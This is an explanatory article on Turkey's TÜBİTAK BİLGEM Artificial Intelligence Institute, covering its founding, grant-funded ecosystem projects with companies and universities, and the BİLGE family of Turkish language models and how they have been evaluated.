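# The TÜBİTAK BİLGEM Artificial Intelligence Institute: its origins, research programmes and role in the Turkish state

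## What is the institute, and how did it come about?

The Artificial Intelligence Institute (Yapay Zekâ Enstitüsü, or YZE) is a Turkish state research institute that develops AI technology with companies, universities and public bodies. It is one of the six institutes of BİLGEM, a research centre for informatics and information security. BİLGEM belongs to TÜBİTAK, the Scientific and Technological Research Council of Turkey. The institute runs six sector programmes, which it calls competence centres, and contributes to the government's AI policy. BİLGEM has developed BİLGE, a family of Turkish large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language.

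The institute is part of BİLGEM, which is part of TÜBİTAK, so it is easy to credit one with another's work. A TÜBİTAK grant is not an institute project, and much of BİLGEM's AI work predates the institute.

### TÜBİTAK and BİLGEM

TÜBİTAK was established by a law of July 1963 and now operates under Presidential Decree No. 4 of July 2018. According to the council's 2020 activity report, *Faaliyet Raporu 2020*, the decree gives it its own legal personality and administrative and financial autonomy, and makes it a "related body" of the Ministry of Industry and Technology. A board of seven takes the main decisions. Its members serve three-year terms, with a maximum of two, according to Sayıştay, the Turkish Court of Accounts. The ministry is still closely involved. TÜBİTAK needs the minister's approval to set up a company, and it was the minister who announced the plan for an AI institute.

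The council both funds and conducts research. One of its directorates gives grants to academics and public bodies, another, TEYDEB, supports companies, and a third gives scholarships. TÜBİTAK also runs eight research centres and institutes, including BİLGEM, the Marmara Research Centre and institutes for space and rail transport.

TÜBİTAK both funds the AI institute's projects and takes part in them. The institute's director, Mehmet Haklıdır, described the arrangement to a parliamentary commission in February 2025, according to the minutes in Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi's *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025). A company with a need, a start-up and a university form a consortium, the institute joins it, and TEYDEB, another arm of TÜBİTAK, funds the project.

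TÜBİTAK BİLGEM gives its founding year as 2010, when the National Research Institute of Electronics and Cryptology merged with the Information Technologies Institute. Both still exist as institutes within the centre. The centre's four other institutes are the AI institute, the Cyber Security Institute, the Software Technologies Research Institute and the Advanced Technologies Research Institute, which develops electronic systems. BİLGEM has more than 1,600 staff on two campuses, one in Ankara and one at its headquarters in Gebze, in the province of Kocaeli.

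The first purpose TÜBİTAK lists for BİLGEM is to contribute to Turkey's defence, and the centre's fields include cryptology, electronic warfare and sensor systems. Some of the institute's projects, such as school tests and air-quality sensors, fit slightly oddly with that work, but BİLGEM was already doing a lot of AI research, which makes it a more natural place for the institute.

### AI research before the institute

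TÜBİTAK had an AI department almost thirty years before it founded the institute. Haklıdır told the commission that the department opened in 1991 at the Marmara Research Centre in Gebze and was the first to carry the name "artificial intelligence". It began by converting texts in Ottoman and Cyrillic script. A later TÜBİTAK project let F-16 pilots fight an AI opponent, at first on the ground and then in the aircraft. The airborne version was still in development when Haklıdır started at TÜBİTAK in 2005.

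This account comes from the institute's own director, who had an incentive to emphasise a long history. The Marmara Research Centre is also separate from BİLGEM. The 1991 department was a predecessor of TÜBİTAK's AI work in general, but Haklıdır's account does not show that the institute grew directly out of it.

A closer forerunner is B3LAB, BİLGEM's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Laboratory. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *From Artificial Intelligence Capabilities to Collaboration Opportunities* (2020), slides from late January aimed at possible partners in European research projects, describes the laboratory's equipment and staff. B3LAB had a 40-square-metre prototype data centre with room for 400 servers, and a cloud system with 2,500 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory. On top of this it offered Safir Intelligence, which let customers use machine learning as a service without running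 the machines themselves.

B3LAB was one of six BİLGEM departments that did AI research at the time. The other five worked on:

- speech and language
- image analysis and broadcasting
- border and homeland security
- intelligent transport
- communication and signal processing

BİLGEM counted 92 researchers across all of them, of whom 14 had a doctorate, 37 a master's degree and 41 a bachelor's degree. It also listed 18 doctoral and 24 master's students, who were presumably among these 92.

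These departments worked for outside customers. BİLGEM was using prices collected from shops' websites to forecast inflation for the Turkish Statistical Institute and to work out which products best predict inflation. It was developing a data system for the Ministry of Trade to help customs officers with surveillance. It was also preparing trials of automated trucks at the border between Greece and Turkey as part of the European project 5G-MOBIX.

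BİLGEM already had AI researchers when the state founded the institute, but it had no single body for AI. The researchers worked in departments that each had another main subject, such as transport or border security, and a company that wanted help with AI had no obvious place to ask for it.

### From announcement to institute, 2019–2021

On 22 August 2019 Mustafa Varank, then Minister of Industry and Technology, announced at a Turkish-German conference on AI in Berlin that Turkey would set up its first AI institute within TÜBİTAK. Daily Sabah's *Turkey to establish artificial intelligence institute* (2019) reported that the institute would draw up a roadmap and link the private sector with public policy. Varank also wanted it to support innovation and train experts. The institute's official duties still include all of these aims.

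Six months later, on 21 and 22 February 2020, the "National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Artificial Intelligence Institute Workshop" took place at TÜBİTAK's Gebze campus. The Ministry of Industry and Technology and the Turkish presidency's Digital Transformation Office helped organise it. Varank attended with his deputy Mehmet Fatih Kacır, TÜBİTAK's president Hasan Mandal and Ali Taha Koç, the head of the Digital Transformation Office.

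The speeches reported in BThaber's *Priorities are transparency, privacy and security* (2020) are almost all about the strategy. Koç said that his office had consulted 16 ministries, 9 affiliated institutions, 55 academics, 103 field experts and 8 non-governmental organisations, and that the workshop was meant to complete the document. The government did not publish the strategy until August 2021. Varank announced at the workshop that Turkey's national combat aircraft would use an AI platform from B3LAB. BThaber does not mention how the institute would work or who would pay for it, although half of the workshop's title was about the institute.

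The institute was probably founded in 2020. BİLGEM's slides from January 2020 list no AI institute among its departments, but TÜBİTAK's activity report for 2020 names it as one of BİLGEM's six institutes. Because TÜBİTAK wrote the report after the year had ended, the institute may not have been founded until early 2021, but the report describes the council as it stood in 2020.

The start of the institute's actual work is harder to date, but the best estimate is 2021. By then the institute had its place in TÜBİTAK's structure, and its official statement of purpose refers to the national strategy of August that year. In February 2022 TÜBİTAK BİLGEM (2022) was advertising AI research posts, including one for a data analyst.

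Accounts give different founding years, none of them plainly wrong, because each counts from a different step in the institute's creation. The minister announced it in 2019, it first appeared in TÜBİTAK's structure in 2020, and it started work in 2021.

Decree No. 4 gives TÜBİTAK a standing power to found centres and institutes in strategic fields, so the AI institute needed no law of its own. The decree's clause on companies requires ministerial approval, but its clause on institutes does not. TÜBİTAK's board, its highest body, therefore most likely founded the institute by its own decision. This is an inference from the decree, because BİLGEM's public profile of the institute does not cite a founding decision or give a date.

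It is unclear whether the institute was at first directly under TÜBİTAK. Varank described it in 2019 as "within" TÜBİTAK, which fits either arrangement because BİLGEM is itself within TÜBİTAK. TÜBİTAK's 2020 report lists eight research units that answer directly to the council, and the AI institute is not among them. It appears under BİLGEM instead, as it does in the *Faaliyet Raporu 2021*. If the institute was ever directly under TÜBİTAK, that arrangement had ended by the time TÜBİTAK first reported on it.

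### Offices, staff and directors

The institute's offices are most probably in Gebze. Haklıdır's personal page, Haklidir, gives a Gebze postal address, and the AI jobs that BİLGEM advertised in early 2022 were also in Gebze. Both TÜBİTAK activity reports list the software, cyber security and advanced technologies institutes as examples of BİLGEM institutes with operations in Ankara. The AI institute is not listed, but it could still have some staff there because the reports give only examples. The parliamentary visit of 2025 is not evidence of an Ankara office, because TÜBİTAK's space institute hosted it.

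The institute's profile, TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *Who We Are*, gives no headcount or budget for it. The figure of 1,600 staff covers BİLGEM as a whole. The 92 AI researchers of January 2020 are best read as a pool from which the institute could draw, because they worked in six departments before it existed and some of that work seems to have stayed there. When Haklıdır described CİNGÖZ, a project to detect fake images and video, he said it was run by BİLGEM and one of its image laboratories, and did not name the institute.

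The record of who has led the institute is also unclear. Its director is Haklıdır, an engineer with a doctorate in control and automation from Istanbul Technical University. According to his official biography, in TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *Executive Management*, he played an important role in setting up the institute, but the biography gives no date of appointment. In the minutes of February 2025, he says he has been at BİLGEM for one year, after about four and a half years in the private sector. If this is exact, he arrived in early 2024, and at least one other person must have led the institute before him.

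That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. On his personal page, he says he worked at B3LAB and launched the institute's funding calls. An earlier period at TÜBİTAK would explain the work at B3LAB, but not so easily the funding calls, since BİLGEM was announcing such calls in 2023. He may have helped from outside, or the minutes may be wrong. They contain clear mishearings, such as "transforty AI" where Haklıdır must have said "trustworthy AI". The date of his appointment and the name of any predecessor are therefore uncertain.

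### What the institute is supposed to do

TÜBİTAK BİLGEM lists twelve official duties for the institute. They overlap a good deal and are clearer when sorted by kind.

| Kind of duty | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 6 | Pre-competitive cooperation, support for start-ups, joint work with universities, transfer of know-how to companies, links with Turkish and foreign institutions |
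| Training | 3 | Training researchers, holding courses and conferences, giving students access to computing and other infrastructure |
| Technology | 2 | Bringing new AI products into being, following and publishing research |
| Policy | 1 | Work on policies for the use of AI |

Pre-competitive cooperation, the first duty on the list, means that rival firms jointly pay for basic technology they all need but don't compete on. For example, banks might share the cost of a tool for reading Turkish documents while still competing on loans.

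Half of the duties are about getting other people to work together. Even the duty on products is to "ensure the emergence" of them, which the institute could do without building any itself. Yet the same profile opens by stating that the institute develops core technologies in AI. The institute can do both, but its coordination work would be judged by whether its partners' projects succeed, and its research by its own results. The single duty on policy is vaguer than the others, and it gives the institute work to do on policy but no power to decide it.

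BİLGEM also claims that this is the first TÜBİTAK institute to cut across sectors and research fields and focus directly on an emerging technology. The claim has some merit, because most of TÜBİTAK's other institutes serve a sector or an established discipline, such as rail transport, food, energy or defence. An AI institute is not tied to one sector and can work with both banks and farms.

However, the claim depends heavily on the word "emerging". BİLGEM's software and cyber security institutes also serve customers in every sector, and the Marmara Research Centre has long-standing institutes for materials and for genetic engineering and biotechnology. All of these technologies have uses in many industries, and biotechnology was once as new as AI. The AI institute's method is more novel, since BİLGEM also describes the institute as a model of open innovation, in which outside partners help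 develop the technology from the start.

TÜBİTAK may soon also have a national quantum institute. Turkey announced in March 2025 that the institute would coordinate civil and military work on quantum computing, communication and sensing. According to *TÜBİTAK National Quantum Institute Announced* (2025), a notice from SSB, the state's defence industry agency, it is to grow out of a quantum technologies department that BİLGEM set up in 2023.

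## How does it work with companies and universities?

The institute does most of its work through other organisations. Haklıdır told the parliamentary commission in February 2025 that, unlike TÜBİTAK's other institutes, it does not aim to develop AI with its own researchers. He wants it to be the institute of everyone who works on AI in Turkey, according to the minutes published by TBMM, the Turkish parliament. The main exception is the BİLGE language models, which BİLGEM developed itself.

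### Affiliated departments and competence centres

The institute has affiliated research departments instead of a large staff. These are university laboratories, professors' research groups and start-ups that work on its projects without joining it. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *Research Departments* also includes public research centres and other small companies, and lists 18 technical fields, from computer vision and robotics to medical imaging. Teams use TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's application form, *YZE Participation* (2023), to list the AI projects they have worked on, with their role in each, their share of the budget and who paid.

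Haklıdır said that attaching university laboratories was common around the world and that the start-ups were more important. Young AI companies rarely meet academics and struggle to reach the right people. Universities need someone to turn their research into a product that Turkey can sell abroad.

Six competence centres organise this work by sector: manufacturing, farming and food, climate change, finance, e-commerce and education. According to TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *Ecosystem Call*, a company approaches the centre for its sector rather than individual departments, and the centre puts together a team from several of them. For example, a fruit grower who wanted to spot crop disease from the air would go to the farming centre, which might bring together a computer vision laboratory and a remote-sensing start-up.

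The size of the network is unclear because BİLGEM's page on the departments does not list any of them. The number of grant projects is not a good guide either, since a company can apply with partners not affiliated with the institute.

### Sharing the technology that nobody competes on

Haklıdır's main argument for the arrangement is that it allows pre-competitive cooperation, and he gave bank chatbots as an example. If every bank trains its own Turkish language model, each pays for the same computing and solves the same problems, and the chatbots end up too similar to give any bank an advantage. He would rather the banks took a Turkish model from the institute and trained it further on their own financial data.

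He admitted that the line is hard to draw, because companies tend to see almost everything as a possible advantage. The example also assumes that a bank would otherwise train a model from scratch. By early 2025 it could instead adapt a free model such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese DeepSeek, both of which Haklıdır discussed in the same session. That reduces the saving, so the case for a shared model depends more on whether it handles Turkish better.

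This cooperation seems to have gone furthest in finance. Haklıdır said that the institute had recently signed a cooperation protocol with Kredi Kayıt Bürosu, Turkey's credit bureau, and was working with eight state-owned and private banks as a result. He mentioned this only in passing and did not name the banks or say what they were building. The protocol shows that competing banks are willing to cooperate, but not yet that they will pay for a common technology.

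### The ecosystem call, step by step

Most of the institute's known projects with companies come from the ecosystem call, which TÜBİTAK numbers 1711. TEYDEB, TÜBİTAK's company funding arm, has opened a round every year since 2022, and applications for the fifth closed on 18 September 2026. The rules for that round, TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2026), require four kinds of partner:

- **The customer** is a company of any size that needs an AI system for its own use. It defines the problem, provides the data and leads the application.
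- **The technology supplier** is a small or medium-sized company that works on AI.
- **The research partner** is a university laboratory or public research centre that knows the subject.
- **The institute** supports the research and acts as a "catalyst".

A public body, such as the regulator of the sector, can join as a fifth partner.

The customer can find its own partners or ask the institute for help. Either way, the group must discuss its idea with the institute and agree a letter of intent with it before applying. The customer then applies to TEYDEB online. A panel hears the applicant and scores the project out of 100 on its technical novelty, feasibility and economic benefit. TEYDEB rejects projects that score below 60, and a board considers the rest before TÜBİTAK's president gives final approval.

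In the two previous rounds, projects in farming, climate and education got eight extra points, which suggests that TÜBİTAK wanted more of them than it was getting. The 2026 rules contain no such bonus.

A project can last up to 24 months and cost up to 10 million lira. TÜBİTAK pays most of this, but the shares depend on the size of the customer.

| Whose costs | TÜBİTAK pays | Customer pays | Supplier pays |
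|---|---|---|---|
| Technology supplier, with a large customer | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Technology supplier, with a small or medium-sized customer | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Research partner (at most 25% of the budget) | 100% | – | – |
| Customer's own staff (at most 18 person-months) | 60% | 40% | – |

If a large company leads a project at the 10 million lira limit and claims nothing for its own staff, the university might spend 2.5 million and the technology supplier 7.5 million. TÜBİTAK would then pay 7 million, and the company and the supplier would pay 1.5 million each. Because the company pays only 15% of the full cost, it can afford to try something that may fail, which is the purpose of a research grant. But it can also afford to join without being sure that it will use the result.

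The customer paid slightly more in the 2025 round, when it also covered 10% or 20% of the university's costs, according to TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2025), a set of slides for applicants. TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2026), which announces the current round, attributes the changes to lessons from earlier calls but does not specify the lessons.

Once a project starts, the customer manages it. The institute attends regular meetings, visits the site and coordinates the AI work through its own data analysts. It must also share what the partners learn with other companies. Its "transfer laboratories" are responsible for building a catalogue of general solutions, a database of anonymised use cases and libraries of reusable software. Under the rules, the institute receives no share of the project budget for any of this.

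The institute also reports to TEYDEB every three months on the project's progress. It helped shape the application and takes part in the work, so it knows the project well but is not an independent judge of it. TEYDEB has its own monitors, which reduces this problem.

The customer, the supplier and the research partner agree on a contract that sets out who owns the result, and attach it to the application. The institute is not a party to the contract and claims no rights, but it expects the partners to share their data, models and methods so that other companies can benefit, as long as this respects the partners' ownership.

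These two aims conflict, because a manufacturer that has paid for a better production line has little reason to help its rivals build one. The contract also lets it protect what matters most, so how much reaches other companies depends largely on the partners' goodwill.

### Transformers for Gediz Elektrik

One of the projects Haklıdır described to the commission is for Gediz Elektrik, an electricity distributor that wants to know where to put its transformers and how large they should be. The company serves 3.6 million customers in the provinces of İzmir and Manisa, according to its profile on the partnering site b2match.

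A distribution transformer lowers the grid's voltage to a level that homes and businesses can use. If it is too small for its neighbourhood, it overloads and the power may fail. If it is too large, the company has paid for unused capacity. More electricity is lost on the way if the transformer is too far from its customers. The company has to plan years ahead because a transformer stays in place for decades while the area around it changes.

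The partners first forecast how much electricity each area will use, then use the forecast to choose locations and capacities that keep the supply reliable. They also want to predict faults so that Gediz can repair equipment before it breaks, and to test changes on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid, before making them.

Gediz is the customer, the start-up DataFors is the technology supplier and Boğaziçi University is the research partner. Haklıdır did not explain how DataFors and the university divide the work, but the call's current rules require each of them to lead at least one part of the AI work. If Gediz counts as a large company, it pays a fifth of what DataFors spends.

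Haklıdır said that every electricity distributor in Turkey could use the same technology. The case for sharing is stronger here than with the banks, because each distributor has its own region and does not compete with Gediz for customers. A method that works in İzmir would still need new data elsewhere, but the other companies would not have to start from scratch. The project was still running in February 2025, and Haklıdır reported no results, such as fewer power cuts or lower costs.

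### Other projects and training

Three of the projects he described are in education. One tests students and writes each of them a new study plan every week. In another, Galatasaray University and the start-up Summarify are building a tool for Perculus that turns Turkish course material into multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers. In the third, Yeditepe University and the company INOSENS are developing a digital tool for KoçDigital that mentors staff at corporate training academies.

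In another project, the dyeing company Poyraz Boya is working with the technology company Blueit and TÜBİTAK's Marmara Research Centre (MAM) to reuse its wastewater. Different dye recipes leave different chemicals in the water, so the system measures the water as it comes out and directs it automatically, according to MAM's *Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Call*.

The projects also train people, because the research partner can use the grant to pay students. Outside the call, TÜBİTAK supports contests at Teknofest, a Turkish technology festival, for students from secondary school to university. TÜBİTAK's president, Orhan Aydın, told the commission that the contests prepare young people to work in AI, and gave driverless taxis and drones as examples.

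### How much money, and did the projects reach use?

TÜBİTAK funded 65 of the 134 applications in the first four rounds. The counts come from TÜBİTAK's July 2026 slides, *1711*, and the budgets come from the 2025 slides.

| Round | Applications | Funded projects | Total budget (million lira) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22 | 10 | 18.0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 18 | 58.6 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 72.7 |
| 2025 | 53 | 24 | not given |

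The budgets are not adjusted for inflation, which was high in Turkey throughout the period, so real growth was much smaller than nominal growth. Large companies were the customers in about two-thirds of the projects and in 19 of the 24 funded in 2025. The call supports small companies mainly as suppliers.

The published totals differ. The first three rounds add up to 149.3 million lira for 41 projects, but TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2025), the announcement of the fourth round, gives 215.5 million for the same number of projects. TÜBİTAK does not explain the difference. It may have adjusted the larger figure for inflation or included costs that are not in the project budgets.

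The Marmara Research Centre's breakdown of the 2023 round covers 17 of the 18 projects. Eight are in manufacturing, four in climate, three in farming and two in education. Surprisingly, none of them is in finance, which Haklıdır considers very well suited to cooperation. Banks may prefer to work with the institute through the credit bureau, or they may not want to share this kind of project at all.

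By either total, the ecosystem call is a small part of what TÜBİTAK spends on AI. Aydın told the commission that over the previous five years TÜBİTAK had given 1.51 billion lira to 815 AI projects at universities and public bodies, and 4.76 billion to 2,120 projects at companies. The 41 ecosystem projects make up about 2% of the company projects, and their budgets equal 3% to 5% of the company funding. The comparison is rough because the ecosystem budgets include the companies' own money. Even so, most of TÜBİTAK's funding for AI research in Turkish companies goes through grants that don't require the institute's involvement.

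There is much less evidence on whether the projects' results were put to use. TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2023), that year's call, justified a second round partly by the high productivity of the first-round projects. But TÜBİTAK was still waiting for the final reports on those projects in July 2024, according to its slides, *1711* (2024), so the claim can only have rested on early progress. Yet TÜBİTAK's *1711* (2025), the call text for the fourth round, repeats the claim almost word for word.

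The rise to 53 applications in 2025 is better evidence, but it shows demand for the grant rather than working products. TÜBİTAK's slides from July 2026 list the numbers of applications, projects and partners, but not how many customers use the systems the grant helped pay for.

TÜBİTAK should be able to find out, because the current rules require companies to report on commercial use in the first, third and fifth years after funding ends. If the same timetable applies to the ten projects from 2022, their first reports were due in about 2025 and their last are due in about 2029.

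## What Turkish language models has it produced, and how good are they?

BİLGEM's BİLGE family consists of five Turkish language models. The government unveiled it in June 2026, and TÜBİTAK plans to release it on 11 December 2026, according to *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak* (2026), from the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Until then, outsiders can't download and test the models. The main published score comes from BİLGEM's own translation test. Foreign models that anyone can download already handle Turkish well.

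### Why build a Turkish model?

Haklıdır told the parliamentary commission in February 2025 that foreign models learn from very little Turkish. According to the minutes published by Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi, he said that Turkish made up 1.6% of ChatGPT's training data, based on leaks, and 2% of Gemini's, based on Google's own disclosure. In his view, these models only appear to know Turkish and mostly translate.

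But a small share can still be a lot of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 2% of those were Turkish, that would be 300 billion tokens, about as many as BİLGEM had at the time.

Test results also weaken his claim. On TurkBench, a set of Turkish tests, OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120b averaged 78.6 in September 2025. It scored 96 on reading comprehension and 78 on Turkish general knowledge, but only 49 on sentiment analysis and 27 on mathematics. Er, Kesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *CETVEL*, which presents a Turkish benchmark developed partly at Koç University, that such tests often lack variety or culturally relevant content. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model knows Turkey well, but a model that only appeared to know Turkish would be unlikely to score 96 on reading comprehension.

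The cultural argument is stronger. Haklıdır said that ChatGPT answers questions like an American because much of its data comes from American internet forums, and that Turkish children could pick up American racial prejudices from it. He also cited a study that found an ideological slant in all 17 language models it examined. For example, the answers from Alibaba's Qwen favoured the Chinese government when users wrote in Chinese and were more moderate in English. Aydın, TÜBİTAK's president, warned of "digital imperialism" if all AI came from a single culture.

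BİLGE will have a slant too, because it learns from Turkish newspapers and official documents, and Aydın himself said that a neutral model was close to impossible. It would give people in Turkey a useful alternative, but a state body built it, so outsiders should test how it answers contested political questions.

Haklıdır's third argument was that Turkish universities and start-ups would need a domestic model if the large technology companies stopped sharing theirs. As an example of this risk, he mistakenly said that Microsoft had bought 51% of the French developer Mistral, when it had only made a small investment. A company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its newer models to itself. A domestic model is reasonable insurance against that if TÜBİTAK keeps improving it. Haklıdır acknowledged that building one large model and stopping there would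 not be enough.

### Tokens, parameters and base models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, chooses one and repeats until the answer is complete. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to make these estimates, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions.

Models with more parameters are usually more capable but need more expensive hardware. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes of memory and can run on an ordinary laptop. One with 27 billion takes up about 54 gigabytes, more than most personal computers have.

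A base model is trained to predict general text. Developers then train it further for a particular purpose. Haklıdır gave the example of training one on legal texts so that it can help with precedents. To make an assistant, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good answers.

Before any of this, a program called a tokeniser has to split the text into tokens. This is harder in Turkish than in English because Turkish expresses so much through suffixes. *Evlerimizdekilerden*, which means "from the ones in our houses", consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our), *-de* (in), *-ki* (the one that is), another *-ler* and *-den* (from). The table shows two invented but realistic ways to split the word.

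| Tokeniser | Split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Designed mainly for English | ev · l · er · im · iz · de · k · il · er · den | 10 |
| Designed for Turkish | evler · imiz · de · kiler · den | 5 |

A model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, so the second split would halve the computing needed for this word. This is the most likely basis for the claim, reported by Anadolu Ajansı, that BİLGE processes Turkish at nearly half the cost. The agency does not explain the saving or name the model used for comparison.

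The figure is plausible. The Turkish company VNGRS has a language model called Kumru. *Turkish Language-Specific AI*, an article on its launch, describes it as up to 90% more efficient because of its tokeniser. If this means that multilingual models need up to 1.9 times as many tokens, Kumru needs as few as 53% of theirs. But the saving applies only between models of similar size. A model with 27 billion parameters does about three times as much computation per token as one with 9 billion, which would more than cancel out the saving.

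### From 300 billion tokens to a release date

By February 2025 BİLGEM had collected almost 1 trillion tokens of Turkish text, of which about 300 billion remained after cleaning. Haklıdır first told the commission the model had already trained on 300 billion tokens, but later in the same session he said BİLGEM would reach that number in the middle of the month. He wanted 1 trillion tokens within nine months, as well as a model that could handle images and sound at a basic level. TÜBİTAK was funding the project internally.

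It is unclear whether BİLGEM reached its target. Anadolu Ajansı reports a collection of about 1 trillion Turkish words from books, newspapers, official documents and the internet. This is raw text, and if cleaning removed as much as it did in 2025, about 300 billion words would be left. The number of tokens would be higher, since many Turkish words take more than one. None of the five models is described as handling images or sound, so BİLGEM seems to have dropped or postponed that goal.

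In September 2025 BİLGEM published four training datasets through the account BİLGEM NLP on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In November they appeared under the BİLGE name on a second account, BILGEM AI. The datasets contain 5.58 million web texts, 2.87 million stories, 1.3 million mathematics texts and 619,000 entries based on Wikipedia.

The first three have "synthetic" in their names, which means that a computer generated the text. If BİLGEM generated it with a foreign model and then trained BİLGE on it, BİLGE would have picked up some of the foreign influence that Haklıdır wanted to avoid.

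The unveiling took place on 13 June 2026 at the Türkiye AI Summit in Istanbul, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also presented a national action plan for AI. The industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, had already published a video of himself talking to BİLGE. According to CE Report's *Türkiye showcases homegrown AI assistant*, he asked about Turkey's strengths, and BİLGE listed the country's young population, location and manufacturing. The answers were fluent, but most language models could answer such general questions, so the video is weak evidence of the model's quality.

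Kacır also announced that BİLGE would now serve the state as Erdoğan's personal AI assistant. The state news channel TRT Haber repeated this two weeks later in *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'ın yapay zeka asistanı "BİLGE" vitrine çıkıyor*, adding that the model still needed finishing touches before its general release. It is not clear what the assistant does for the president or which of the five models it uses.

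Late on the day of the unveiling, TÜBİTAK clarified that the public could not use BİLGE yet (Haberler, *TÜBİTAK, Türkçe dil modeli altyapısı "Bilge"nin henüz genel kullanıma açılmadığını bildirdi*, 2026). At the end of August, TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's Hugging Face page still listed no public models. As of 5 December 2026, TÜBİTAK had not released BİLGE, and the project's website was counting down to noon on 11 December, a date also given in Euronews' *TÜBİTAK'ın Türkçe yapay zeka modeli Bilge için geri sayım* (2026).

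### The five models

| Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 1 billion | Runs on limited hardware |
| Larger base model | 9 billion | Lets organisations build assistants that answer from their own documents |
| Instruction model | 27 billion | Carries out users' instructions |
| Translation model | 27 billion | Translates between Turkish and English in both directions |
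| Embedding model | not given | Turns Turkish text into numbers for search |

The embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Doktor* and *hekim* both mean "doctor" in Turkish, so a hospital's search for one could also find documents that use only the other.

According to Anadolu Ajansı, BİLGEM trained the two base models from scratch. The agency says only that BİLGEM "developed" the two largest models, so it is unclear whether those were also trained from scratch. Developers usually make an instruction model by training a base model further, but the family has no base model with 27 billion parameters. BİLGEM either trained one that it is not releasing or started from another developer's model.

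Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both have a 27-billion-parameter version, and developers in other countries have adapted them. *BgGPT-Gemma-3-27B-IT Overview*, for example, describes a Bulgarian model whose name includes the Gemma version it is based on. The matching size is only weak evidence that BİLGEM also adapted Gemma. The model cards, the technical descriptions developers normally publish with a model, should settle the question.

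Adapting a foreign model would be an acceptable and cheap way to get good results, but it would contradict *Türkiye's Domestic AI Assistant "Bilge" to be Unveiled on June 13* (2026), which described the assistant's language model as "100 percent domestic". It would also weaken the argument about access, since BİLGE's two largest models would depend on a foreign company for their next upgrade.

The licence is not public either. Users will have to accept it before downloading a model, but they won't have to name their employer. Anadolu Ajansı expects banks and hospitals to build applications on BİLGE, which suggests commercial use will be allowed. It is also unclear whether BİLGEM got permission from the publishers of the books and newspapers it used. Haklıdır told the commission that training on such material could infringe copyright.

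BİLGEM's computing power is unknown, but the computation needed to train a model can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 9 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 5.4 × 10²² operations. A hundred modern AI chips, each managing 400 trillion operations a second, could do this in about 16 days. Training the base models from scratch is thus well within the reach of a state research centre.

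### Which part of BİLGEM built it?

The official accounts credit BİLGEM as a whole. So does *Türkçe Büyük Dil Modeli Projesi*, a page from TÜBİTAK's youth science magazine, Bilim Genç, although the AI institute's director presents the project there.

The AI institute most likely led the work. Haklıdır spoke of the model as his own team's project and, in his bank chatbot example, referred to "the institute" as its developer. But he also said that Turkish language processing was one of BİLGEM's oldest fields and placed it in the Information Technologies Institute, so researchers from there may well have contributed.

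### Why is there no BİLGE chatbot?

TÜBİTAK will release the models but will not offer a website where people can chat with them. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM says its mission is to develop core technology and that it would rather leave applications to others, especially start-ups. This fits the AI institute's reliance on start-ups.

The decision clearly benefits privacy. Users will run BİLGE on their own computers, so TÜBİTAK will not receive their questions, their documents or the model's answers. A hospital, for example, could summarise patients' notes without sending them to TÜBİTAK or a foreign company. *Sıfırdan eğitildi* (Özay, 2026) also reports that the models will be free.

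This protection applies only to people who run the model themselves. If a company offers a chatbot based on BİLGE, that company can see what its customers type. Most people will probably use BİLGE this way, if at all, because they have neither the hardware nor the skill to install it. For them, the December release will change little until somebody builds an application.

### The translation test

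BİLGEM's published result is for "cultural translation" from English to Turkish, in which the model has to find the expression a Turkish speaker would use. In the example on its website, BİLGE translated "rice pudding" as *sütlaç*, the name of the Turkish dessert. Other models gave literal translations such as *tatlı pirinç*, or "sweet rice".

Reports disagree on the score. Haberler's *Yerli dil modeli BİLGE, Türkçe odaklı vitrine çıkıyor* (2026) gave it in June as 44.44 out of 50, whereas Anadolu Ajansı put it at about 44 out of 100 in December. The numbers are so close that they almost certainly refer to the same result, but the first would be 89% of the available points and the second less than half.

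The scale of 100 is more likely, because the December report is newer and refers directly to BİLGEM's published results. The June figure may come from a misunderstanding, for example if the test had 50 questions. BİLGE came first of four models on either scale, but the reports don't name the other three. The ranking means much less if they were small models from two years earlier than if they were the best available. The reports also don't say how many expressions the test contained or who marked the answers.

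Independent tests will not be possible until the release. A ranking of open models for translation between Turkish and English, published by the developer atahanuz in May 2026, gives an idea of the competition. Google's models took the first three places. One of them, TranslateGemma 27B, is a specialised translator with as many parameters as BİLGE's translator. It scored 0.709, just behind the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B at 0.714. TurkBench would be useful for testing the other models because it covers Turkish vocabulary, metaphors and idioms.

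Outside critics have little evidence on which to judge BİLGE for the same reason. Anadolu Ajansı's report quotes Erdoğan and Kacır but no independent researcher.

### Other Turkish models

Haklıdır told the commission in 2025 that TÜBİTAK was the only institution in Turkey developing a base model. Taken literally, this was wrong, because VNGRS had published VBART in 2024. *VBART*, an article about the model, calls it the first large language model trained from scratch for Turkish. The model is based on BART, an older design suited to tasks such as summarising, so Haklıdır may not have counted it. His word for "institution", *kurum*, can also mean a public body, and in that sense he may have been right.

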